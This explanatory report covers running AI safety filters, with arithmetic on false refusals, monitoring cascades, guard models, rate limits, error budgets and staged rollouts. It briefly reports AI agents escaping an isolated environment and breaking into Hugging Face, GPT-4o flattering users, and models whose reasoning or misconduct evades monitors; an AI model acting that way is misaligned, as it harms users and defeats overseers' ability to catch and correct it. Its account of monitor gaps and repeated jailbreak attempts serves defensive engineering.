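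CMOtech UK reported that when Fable 5 launched, its filters sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with a share of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each session contained 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the filters, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

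Anthropic first reduced blocks in biology. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with help from experts, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still recognised harmful content. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the filter.

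Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% figure for biology when Fable 5.1 came out in September, and reported that cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60% for some users. The two biology figures may describe the same change, so multiplying them could count it twice.

Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, yet Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A better classifier could achieve both, but the count also depends on how Anthropic defines a false positive. It describes these false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin because Anthropic intends to block them. Its biology announcement did call such requests false positives. A false refusal rate should include harmless requests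 blocked on purpose as well as those blocked by mistake, because the user gets no answer from Fable either way.

Blocks fell by 55% overall from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. Help Net Security reports drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these two fields accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of those in Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity. With that split, 1,000 blocks would have fallen to 450, with cybersecurity dropping from 750 to 300 and biology from 250 to 150.

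Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but the number of blocked requests can't confirm this, because it also falls if the developer narrows the margin, or if security workers move to Mythos or learn which questions to avoid. The developer can distinguish between these explanations by running both versions of the filter on the same stored requests and on a fixed set of harmful ones. If the new version blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones, it has improved.

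### What happens after the filter objects

A service can respond to a suspicious request or action in several ways:

| Response | What the user gets | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Simple, and gives an attacker no help | Leaves a harmless user with nothing |
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model | Most harmless users still get help | The weaker model must be safe for the same request |
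| User review | A pause and a request for approval | Catches actions the user didn't want | Useless if the user intends harm, and people may approve without reading |
| Stopped task | An agent that halts partway | Prevents further actions | Can leave work half-finished |

Fallback suits a filter with a wide safety margin, because most of the people such a filter affects have done nothing wrong. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which promised to tell users about every fallback. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests, but to the newer Opus 5 for biology requests. The developer has to test each fallback model on the requests it will receive, which include the most suspicious ones.

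Fallback also changes how well the service performs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards sent to it. The combined score of 22.0% implies that Opus handled about 15% of the tasks. The difference between the pass rates doesn't measure the exact loss from fallback, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

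A developer also has to decide whether to tell users about the switch. Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5's answers subtly worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing a rival frontier model. Hiding the measure would make it harder for a competitor to learn which requests trigger it. But honest users could not tell a deliberately poor answer from the model's best effort, and researchers could no longer trust their measurements. Understanding AI reports that, after strong criticism, Anthropic changed the measure to a visible fallback the day after the launch.

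### Monitoring what Astra does with its tools

If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the company's backups, the request and the agent's report may both look harmless. To catch the problem, the service has to compare the agent's actions with what the user authorised.

OpenAI runs what it calls misalignment monitoring on all public use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It acknowledges a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The monitors read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Astra's reasoning was already less reliable evidence than its predecessor's, and thezvi reports that reliability fell further in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

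On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a description of its internal monitoring system, which it also uses, with adjustments, for part of the public use of its models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe four layers:

1. Probes read the model's activations and flag anything that might be a problem. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
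2. Another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

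This is a cascade like Anthropic's, but OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes flag 20,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, the random sample adds 49,000 of the remaining 980,000. If the reviewing model finds three real problems in that sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in total, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175.

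The sample more than triples the number of sessions the second layer reviews, but the cascade is still much cheaper than reviewing everything. If a review costs 10% as much as the session itself, reviewing every session would add 10% to the cost of the service, while reviewing these 69,000 would add about 0.7%. OpenAI skips the first layer for its most advanced reinforcement learning and its employees' use of its coding agent, and sends all of that activity directly to the reviewing model.

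The reviewing model checks this internal work at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier notes to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop a long attack, but a single harmful command takes seconds and could finish before the next check.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after leaving it. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI also knew what kind of attack to look for when it improved the monitors, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test. The original failure happened because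 OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal use with tools. Anthropic is testing automated monitoring of prompts and answers that are kept on the customer's own systems, for customers who don't want a developer to store their data. Salesforce and Stripe are among the companies taking part, according to Help Net Security.

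### Guard models that other companies can run

A company that hosts an open-weight model has to provide its own filter. It can download a guard model, a classifier with published weights that judges requests, answers or both. These are some of the main ones:

| Guard model | What it checks | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Requests and answers | Established the use of language models as open guards |
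| WildGuard | Requests and answers | Training on adversarial examples |
| ShieldGemma | Requests and answers | Fixed safety categories |
| PolyGuard | Requests and answers | Support for several policies |
| Qwen3Guard | Requests and answers | A "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and a version for streamed answers |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Requests only | A detailed constitution, with training examples in 46 languages |

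HaloGuard applies Anthropic's constitutional method to an open model. Astroware AI, its developer, wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the company generated matching harmless examples on the same topic with similar vocabulary. A guard trained on such pairs has to learn what the user intends, because alarming words alone no longer distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

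*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version of its guard, with 0.8 billion weights, had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 across seven public tests. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. The score was higher than that of any competing open guard in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion weights. The version with 4 billion weights scored 92.0. HaloGuard's developers chose the tests and ran the competing models themselves, and independent comparisons that could confirm the ranking are hard to find.

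The error rates are more useful than the ranking for planning a service. The smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, the imagined service with 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, would catch 905 harmful requests and block almost 43,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's much lower false-flag rate of 0.05% isn't directly comparable, because public tests deliberately include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while most live requests are clear-cut. A company therefore needs to test a guard on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

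A guard with these error rates would work better as the first stage of a cascade than as the final check. It would send about 4.4% of the traffic, slightly less than Anthropic's probe did, to a larger model that could clear most of the harmless requests. The 95 harmful requests it missed would still get through unless the company also checked the answers, which HaloGuard can't do.

Companies that host an open model can also build probes, because having the weights lets them read the model's activations. *Rogue AI agents* points out that customers of a closed model see its output, tool use and logs but generally not its activations, so they have to trust the provider to check them. To train a probe, a company needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and it has to retrain and test the probe whenever it changes the underlying model.

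## Rates, budgets and expected failures

Recall and false refusal rates don't tell an operator how many customers a filter will annoy or how many reviewers to hire. A single invented service is enough to work through the arithmetic. It has these features, all of them assumptions:

- It handles 10,000,000 exchanges a day, each made up of a request and its answer.
- The base rate is 1 harmful exchange in 100,000.
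- Its filter has 95% recall.
- Its false refusal rate is 0.05%, close to what Anthropic measured for its newest classifiers on live traffic.

### Why most flags are wrong

On an average day, 100 exchanges are harmful. The filter catches 95 and misses 5. It also blocks 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 5,000. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

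where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false refusal rate. Here it is 95 in 5,095, or 1.9%.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A filter that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a fiftieth of its assumed value.

Precision also depends on who uses the service. The same filter gives very different results at other base rates:

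| Base rate | Harmful exchanges caught per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |

An operator rarely knows its base rate of harmful exchanges well. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges contains one harmful exchange on average and may easily contain none.

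### Automatic bans and human review

Low precision makes it dangerous to ban accounts automatically. Suppose the service has 500,000 users who each have 20 exchanges a day. Over a month, a harmless user has 600 exchanges and a 26% chance of at least one false flag. Banning users at their first flag would remove about 130,000 harmless users in that month.

Banning users only after three flags in a month would still ban many harmless people, because false flags cluster on those whose work resembles misuse, such as toxicologists and security engineers. Suppose 1% of users do such work and receive half of the month's 150,000 false flags. These 5,000 specialists would average about 15 each, so the rule would ban nearly all of them. If false flags fell on users at random, only about 1,800 harmless users would reach three.

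Human review avoids this but needs many staff. If each reviewer handles 100 cases a day, at just under five minutes each, 5,095 daily flags require 51 reviewers. Covering weekends raises that to about 72 people, each working five days a week. A typical reviewer sees two real cases and 98 false alarms a day and may start dismissing flags out of habit. If reviewers wrongly clear one real case in ten, about 86 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges lead to action against an account.

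A larger model could screen the flags before people review them. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real cases, about 590 flags would remain, which six reviewers could handle. About one in seven would be real. However, five more harmful exchanges would never reach a reviewer.

Published ban figures don't measure a filter's precision. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, an appeal success rate of about 10.6%. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, a rate of 3.3%. The rate may have risen because of more wrongful bans, more lenient reviewers or more appeals from people with a good case. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including ones unrelated to classifiers, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

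### How errors add up in agents

An agent may open files, run commands and search the web hundreds of times to complete one task. If the service screens every step, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter has a false refusal rate of 0.05% per step and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 1% of harmless 20-step tasks, 9.5% of 200-step tasks and 39% of 1,000-step tasks. To interrupt only 1% of 200-step tasks, it would need a false refusal rate of about 0.005% per step.

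The steps of a task share a subject and much of their text, so the filter's errors on them aren't independent. In the extreme case, the filter would flag every step of a few tasks and no step of the others. It would then interrupt only 0.05% of tasks, although the average number of false alarms per task would be the same. If a service's errors are positively related, the share of tasks interrupted lies between 0.05% and 9.5%.

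An average false refusal rate can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 1% of harmless tasks involve security code and have a false refusal rate of 2% per step, while the rate on other tasks is low enough to keep the average at 0.05%. About 7% of all 200-step tasks would be interrupted, including 98% of the security tasks. A security engineer would find the agent useless even though the operator's overall figures looked acceptable.

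Operators can screen fewer steps. If a task includes ten actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending messages, checking only those reduces the chance of an interruption to 0.5%. However, an agent can still do harm through a series of small steps, none of which triggers a check.

Repeated screening helps less against attackers than multiplying the miss rates suggests. If a task had five harmful steps and the filter independently caught each with 95% probability, it would miss all five only about three times in 10 million. But a jailbreak that gets one step past the filter will often work on the next, so the real chance could be far higher.

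### What a cascade costs

A two-stage cascade uses an average of c₁ + e·c₂ compute per exchange, where *c₁* is the compute for the first check, which runs on every exchange, and *c₂* is the compute for the second, which runs on the share *e* that the first passes on. In a cascade built by Anthropic, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of it, the same share that Anthropic reports. Halving the first check's compute would therefore save 38% of the total, while halving the second's would save 12%. Anthropic then replaced the first classifier with a probe that used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. For this version the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier average, which matches the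 roughly eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports.

Delay adds up in the same way, but the average is misleading. If a slow check receives 5.5% of exchanges and delays each by half a second, the average delay is less than 0.03 seconds. At 10 million exchanges a day, however, 550,000 wait the full half-second, and an agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task loses 5.5 seconds on average.

The operator of the hypothetical service could choose among these settings for the low-compute check. We assume that this check uses 0.1% as much compute as generating the answer, and that the high-compute check uses 10%. The values in the last two columns are also assumptions.

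| Share escalated | Costly checks per day | Added compute | Harmful exchanges missed per day | Harmless exchanges refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.2% | 17 | 3,000 |
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 0.65% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 2.1% | 2 | 7,000 |

Raising the rate of compute-heavy checks from 1% to 5.5% catches 12 more harmful exchanges a day, with about 37,500 additional checks for each one caught. Raising it to 20% catches only three more, with more than 480,000 additional checks for each, and both increases add 2,000 refusals. An operator with only 1% of its compute to spare can't run the 20% setting. It could save compute by letting the lightweight check block some requests on its own, but harmless users would then face more refusals.

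### When checks and the model compete for processors

These averages don't show surges. The hypothetical service handles about 116 exchanges a second, of which 6.4 go to the compute-intensive check. Suppose the operator has built capacity for ten a second. Then news breaks of a serious software flaw, thousands of people ask about it, and the share of suspicious exchanges triples. The compute-intensive check now receives 19 a second, although total traffic hasn't grown. After ten minutes, nearly 5,500 exchanges are waiting, and a new arrival faces a wait of about nine minutes.

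If the checks run on the same processors as the model, a general rise in demand has a similar effect, because processors generating answers are unavailable for checking them. The operator must then hold answers back, turn users away or release answers unchecked.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a handbook chapter for engineers, recommends serving lower-quality results that take less computation when servers approach overload. For example, a search engine can search only part of its index, and most users will hardly notice. The same remedy is risky for a safety check. A check that uses less computation misses more attacks, and skipping the check lets content through unchecked, which is known as failing open. An attacker could also cause the overload deliberately.

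Automatic retries make the overload worse. In one of the chapter's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. Clients retry the 100 rejected requests a second later, when another 10,100 arrive, so the excess keeps growing. Retries at several layers of software also multiply, so three layers that each try four times can turn one request into 64. Each retry may also give a harmful request another chance to get past a safety filter. The service should therefore mark a refusal as final, so that client software doesn't retry the request.

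An operator can reserve processors for the checks and accept new requests only as fast as it can check them. During a surge, users then get an error instead of an unchecked answer. Google also warns that software paths engineers never use often don't work, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise them. An operator can use such a test to confirm that its filter fails closed.

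Limits on individual customers help too. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer whose traffic grows faster can get a slow-down error, even if it is within its other limits.

### Usage limits as a safety control

Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company restricts use of its API "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". It limits requests per minute, input and output tokens per minute, and monthly spending. As of late November 2026, organisations could spend up to $500 a month on the lowest standard tier and $200,000 on the highest. New customers may start with lower limits until they build up a history.

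How well a limit on attempts protects against jailbreaks depends on how often an attempt works. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000 and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Ten accounts with 1,000 attempts each raise it to 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances may improve faster than this.

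Published limits are far too high to stop an attacker from making 1,000 attempts. The lowest standard limit for Anthropic's Fable 5 models is 4,000 requests a minute, enough for 1,000 attempts in 15 seconds. The limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute is tighter, and would stretch the attempts to ten minutes if each answer had 1,000 tokens. The spending cap could matter more, but if an attempt cost 5 cents, $500 would still pay for 10,000 attempts in a month, which would give the attacker a 63% chance of success.

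These limits have to be generous because a busy company sends thousands of legitimate requests a minute. A limit on blocked exchanges can be much stricter. If the invented service suspended an account for review after 20 blocks, an attacker whose failed attempts were all blocked would have only a 0.2% chance of success per account and would need 500 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Most harmless users would stay well below 20 blocks a month, though the specialists with 15 false flags might come close.

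A limit on each account works only as well as the identity check that stops one user from opening many accounts. The companies that Anthropic caught harvesting Claude's answers had so many false accounts that a limit on each would hardly have slowed them. Spending history is a weak substitute for an identity check. In September 2026, OpenAI let an organisation that had paid it $5 spend up to $100 a month, and one that had paid $1,000 spend up to $200,000 a month. A well-funded attacker can meet this condition as easily as an honest company, though the rule makes sense as protection against unpaid bills.

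OpenAI also applies its limits to organisations and projects instead of individual users. If 10,000 people use an app through one company's account, a single abuser can go unnoticed in the combined traffic. OpenAI advises such companies to cap each user's activity and stop or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap.

Spending caps also limit the damage from accidents. A stolen API key or an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill overnight, but a hard cap stops it at a known amount. OpenAI says customers can set such caps for an organisation or a project, and that retrying a request won't restore access once a cap is reached. However, caps also interrupt legitimate work. An Anthropic customer that reaches its tier's cap loses access until the next month unless it gets a higher limit.

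Limiting how long an agent may run reduces the chance that it exceeds its permissions in any one run. Suppose an agent takes a step every ten seconds and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding its permissions at each step. In half an hour it takes 180 steps, and the chance that it does so at least once is 0.18%. In 24 hours it takes 8,640 steps, and the chance rises to 8.3%. If the user just restarts the agent every half-hour, the total risk over the day is unchanged. A time limit helps only if a person or program checks the work before the next run, or if the restart removes access that the agent had acquired.

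Developers have also had commercial reasons to restrict long runs. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers after some had kept its coding agent running day and night. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic said that one customer's use of the model on a $200 plan had cost tens of thousands of dollars. A weekly limit caps an agent's total activity but doesn't prevent it from doing harm early in a run.

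### How Anthropic rationed Fable 5

The return of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 shows how a capacity limit differs from a safety limit. When US export controls ended, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable from 1 July. After 7 July, they were to pay for it separately with usage credits.

Anthropic postponed the change more than once. Willison (2026) explains that the company had wanted to gauge demand and available computing power before promising subscribers cheap access. He attributes one extension, to 19 July, to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) quotes an announcement that Anthropic would then keep Fable in its more expensive plans. Under the same announcement, Pro and standard Team subscribers got a single $100 credit and had to pay for further use.

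Even the more expensive plans lost some access. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that a temporary bonus ended at the same time, which reduced ordinary limits by a third, so half of the allowance was also a third smaller than before. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage.

By early December, the arrangement also covered Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* states that subscribers to the more expensive plans can use up to half of their weekly limits on these models, which consume the allowance faster than other models. Anyone who reaches the limit can buy credits to continue.

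Credits are a sensible way to ration scarce processors, because people who value the model most can pay for more of it. They do little for safety, since an attacker can buy more attempts too. If a limit is meant to protect against misuse, the developer has to require a further check before raising it, however much the customer will pay.

### Error budgets for refusals and outages

In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, teams agree on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept over a set period. If the service stays within the budget, the team can keep releasing changes. If it exceeds the budget, the team stops new releases while engineers fix the problem.

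*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a rule at Google for when to halt changes to a service. A service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly has an error budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million requests. When errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults. Changes caused roughly 70% of Google's outages, so halting them is a reasonable response. The policy also specifies who resolves disputes about the error count.

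The invented AI service could budget for false refusals in the same way. It handles 280 million exchanges in four weeks and normally refuses about 140,000 harmless ones. A budget of 0.06% would allow 168,000, or 28,000 more than normal. If a filter update doubled the false refusal rate, the extra 5,000 refusals a day would use up that margin in less than six days. The team would then have to repair the filter before releasing anything else that might increase refusals.

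The exemption for security fixes matters even more here than in Thurgood's example. A patch for a jailbreak may increase refusals, as Anthropic's retrained classifier did when Fable 5 returned in July. The operator should release it anyway and count the extra refusals against the budget. The operator also needs people to review a sample of blocks to estimate false refusals, because the software can't identify mistaken blocks.

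Outages need a separate budget. If the filter failed closed for an hour, it would turn away about 417,000 exchanges, more than twice the four-week budget for refusals. A 99.9% availability target allows only 40 minutes of complete outage in four weeks, so an hour-long outage would exceed that limit too. Google Cloud (2018) notes that under a strict rule, a single large outage can freeze releases for a month, which may be unacceptable in practice. It suggests sharply slowing releases instead, to give engineers time to fix the cause.

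Budgets suit refusals and outages because these failures are frequent, a team can count them within days, and most of the harm is reversible. A person who gets no answer can usually try again or use another service. But a team that is accountable only for refusals and outages has an incentive to let answers through unchecked when its filter fails, because an unchecked answer doesn't count as an error.

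### Why rare catastrophes don't fit a budget

A budget for missed attacks doesn't account for how much harm each one could do. The hypothetical service misses five harmful exchanges a day, or 140 in four weeks, so a team could agree to stop releases at 150. That might work if all of them were insults. But if one gave a competent group the missing step for a biological weapon, the service would still be within its budget.

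Google's own engineers describe similar limits in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. They write that some products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data, and they describe these as error budgets of zero. A zero budget can't work as a rule for when to release, because no filter catches everything and a single miss would stop releases. The operator also can't count misses reliably, because it doesn't see most of the exchanges its filter misses and may learn of a catastrophic one only after the damage.

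Expected value, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost, is an unreliable way to compare rare disasters with everyday refusals when the probability and cost of a disaster are guesses. If one missed exchange in 10 million contributes to a disaster that costs $1 billion, the service's 1,825 misses a year have an expected cost of about $180,000, which wouldn't justify much extra spending on safeguards. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the disaster costs $1 trillion, the expected cost is about $18 billion a year, or 100,000 times as much. Doubling the number of misses, which the operator can at least try to measure, would only double the result.

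In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute critical of AI developers, points to a deeper problem with borrowing from established fields. In those fields, the worst possible disaster is far smaller than human extinction, and the system being assessed can't actively undermine the assessment. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction will give the first difference less weight. The second applies to smaller disasters too, because a model that hides its misconduct makes any count of failures too low.

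Expected value can still help an operator choose between two safeguards against the same harm. If two filters have the same cost and false refusal rate but one misses half as many weapons requests, that one is better however severe a disaster would be, provided that the requests it misses aren't more dangerous. If it also refuses more harmless requests, the choice depends again on a guess about severity.

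For rare, severe harm, Google's engineers suggest looking for hazard states, conditions in which bad luck is enough to cause a loss. In 2021, an automatic system at Google used wrong data to plan a cut in a critical service's computing resources. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but never notified anyone, and a major outage followed. People could have removed the hazard at any time during those weeks.

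An AI operator can look for comparable conditions, such as a filter that lets answers through unchecked, a monitor that someone forgot to switch on, or a known jailbreak that still works. OpenAI's missing monitors before the Hugging Face break-in were a hazard state. The operator can count such conditions without waiting for a disaster or estimating the damage it would do, and can require that each one be fixed immediately instead of allowing a certain number per month.

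## Rolling out in steps and catching faults

Hazards often enter a running service through updates. In a staged rollout, the developer uses a new version for a small share of users or traffic, compares it with the old one and widens access only if the results are acceptable. This tests the new version on requests that users actually send, including those that pre-release testers didn't think of.

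### From a hidden copy to full traffic

Companies differ in the number and length of the steps, but a complete rollout goes roughly as follows.

1. **Write the stopping rule.** The team describes the change and decides which results would halt it, before it has seen any.
2. **Run the new version unseen.** A shadow deployment gives it copies of live requests. An agent also needs simulated tools at this stage, or it would send every email twice.
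3. **Open it to staff.** Employees use exactly the software that customers will get.
4. **Open it to a small share of traffic.** Perhaps 1% of users get the new version. Engineers call this group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. The service assigns whole users instead of single requests, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a conversation.
5. **Compare.** The team checks the canary group against a random group that used the old version during the same hours. A comparison with last week could confuse the effect of the update with that of a school holiday.
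6. **Widen.** The share rises to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. The team pauses at each step, for what engineers call a soak period, so that slower evidence such as complaints can arrive.
7. **Keep the old version ready.** It stays available with its own prompt and filters until the team is confident in the new one.

A patch for a jailbreak needs a faster schedule, because while only 1% of traffic has the new filter, attackers can still use the jailbreak on the other 99%. The team can do most of its checking in the unseen run, which shows how many more harmless requests the patched filter would block, and then move all traffic to the new filter within hours.

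### Which changes have to pass the gate

The answer a user gets depends on much more than the model's weights. A change to any of these parts can make it worse:

| Part | Example of a change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on users' ratings | The model learns to flatter |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A limit on the length of answers | The model leaves out necessary work |
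| Classifier | A lower threshold for blocking | Harmless users get more refusals |
| Routing | A new way to spread traffic over servers | Requests reach servers with the wrong settings |
| Sampling code, which picks each token | A faster method | The model produces words that make no sense |
| Tools | New limits on the commands an agent runs | Commands fail or slow down without an error message |
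| Hardware | A different type of processor | Small differences in calculation change the answers |

A model's version number often doesn't reflect changes to other parts of the system. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025, an update to the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, while the version number stayed the same. A release record should therefore identify every part of the system, including the software that runs the model.

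Keeping track of the combination is difficult when engineers run many experiments at once. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on for some users. Sixty on-off switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

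OpenAI also found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and took it out of service. A fault in the sampling code had made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A separate change had added two line breaks to the text sent to the model, and OpenAI concluded it was harmless.

### How many requests a rollout needs

Suppose the imagined service, which handles 10,000,000 requests a day, gets a new version that fails badly once in 10,000 requests. By the rule used for clean test runs, the team needs about 30,000 requests, three times 10,000, for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

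| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to reach 30,000 requests | Expected failures by then | Further failures during a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 3 | 100 |
| 100% | 4.3 minutes | 3 | 1,000 |

If software recognises each failure immediately, a small share doesn't spare any users. About three failures occur before the team has its 30,000 requests, whether that takes seven hours or four minutes. A small share helps when detection takes a fixed amount of time, for example because a person reviews the conversations the next day. The expected failure exposure is

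E = p·(N + s·V·d)

where *p* is the failure rate, *N* the number of requests the team needs, *s* the share of traffic on the new version, *V* the daily traffic and *d* the delay in days. With a one-day delay, the exposure is about 13 failures at 1% of traffic and 1,003 at full traffic.

Real faults usually take longer to find. If users report only one failure in ten, the team needs 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one report. Collecting that many requests takes three days at 1% of traffic.

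The old version may also fail sometimes. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 requests and the new one fails twice. The team needs about 185,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting them takes nearly two days at 1% of traffic, and longer in practice because requests from the same user tend to be similar.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

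In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed its tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

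The update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use stored prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' impressions.

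The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and started a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back before paying users.

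At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI took two days to roll out the update and about three to recognise the problem, so by then every user had the faulty version. Limiting the update to 1% of users over the weekend would have spared most people. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoy agreeable answers.

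OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, so they can't replace a random sample.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

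Claude users began to complain of worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
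- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU processors. The model occasionally produced tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **Token selection.** New sampling code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processors, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. An older workaround had hidden this fault, but Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the underlying cause.

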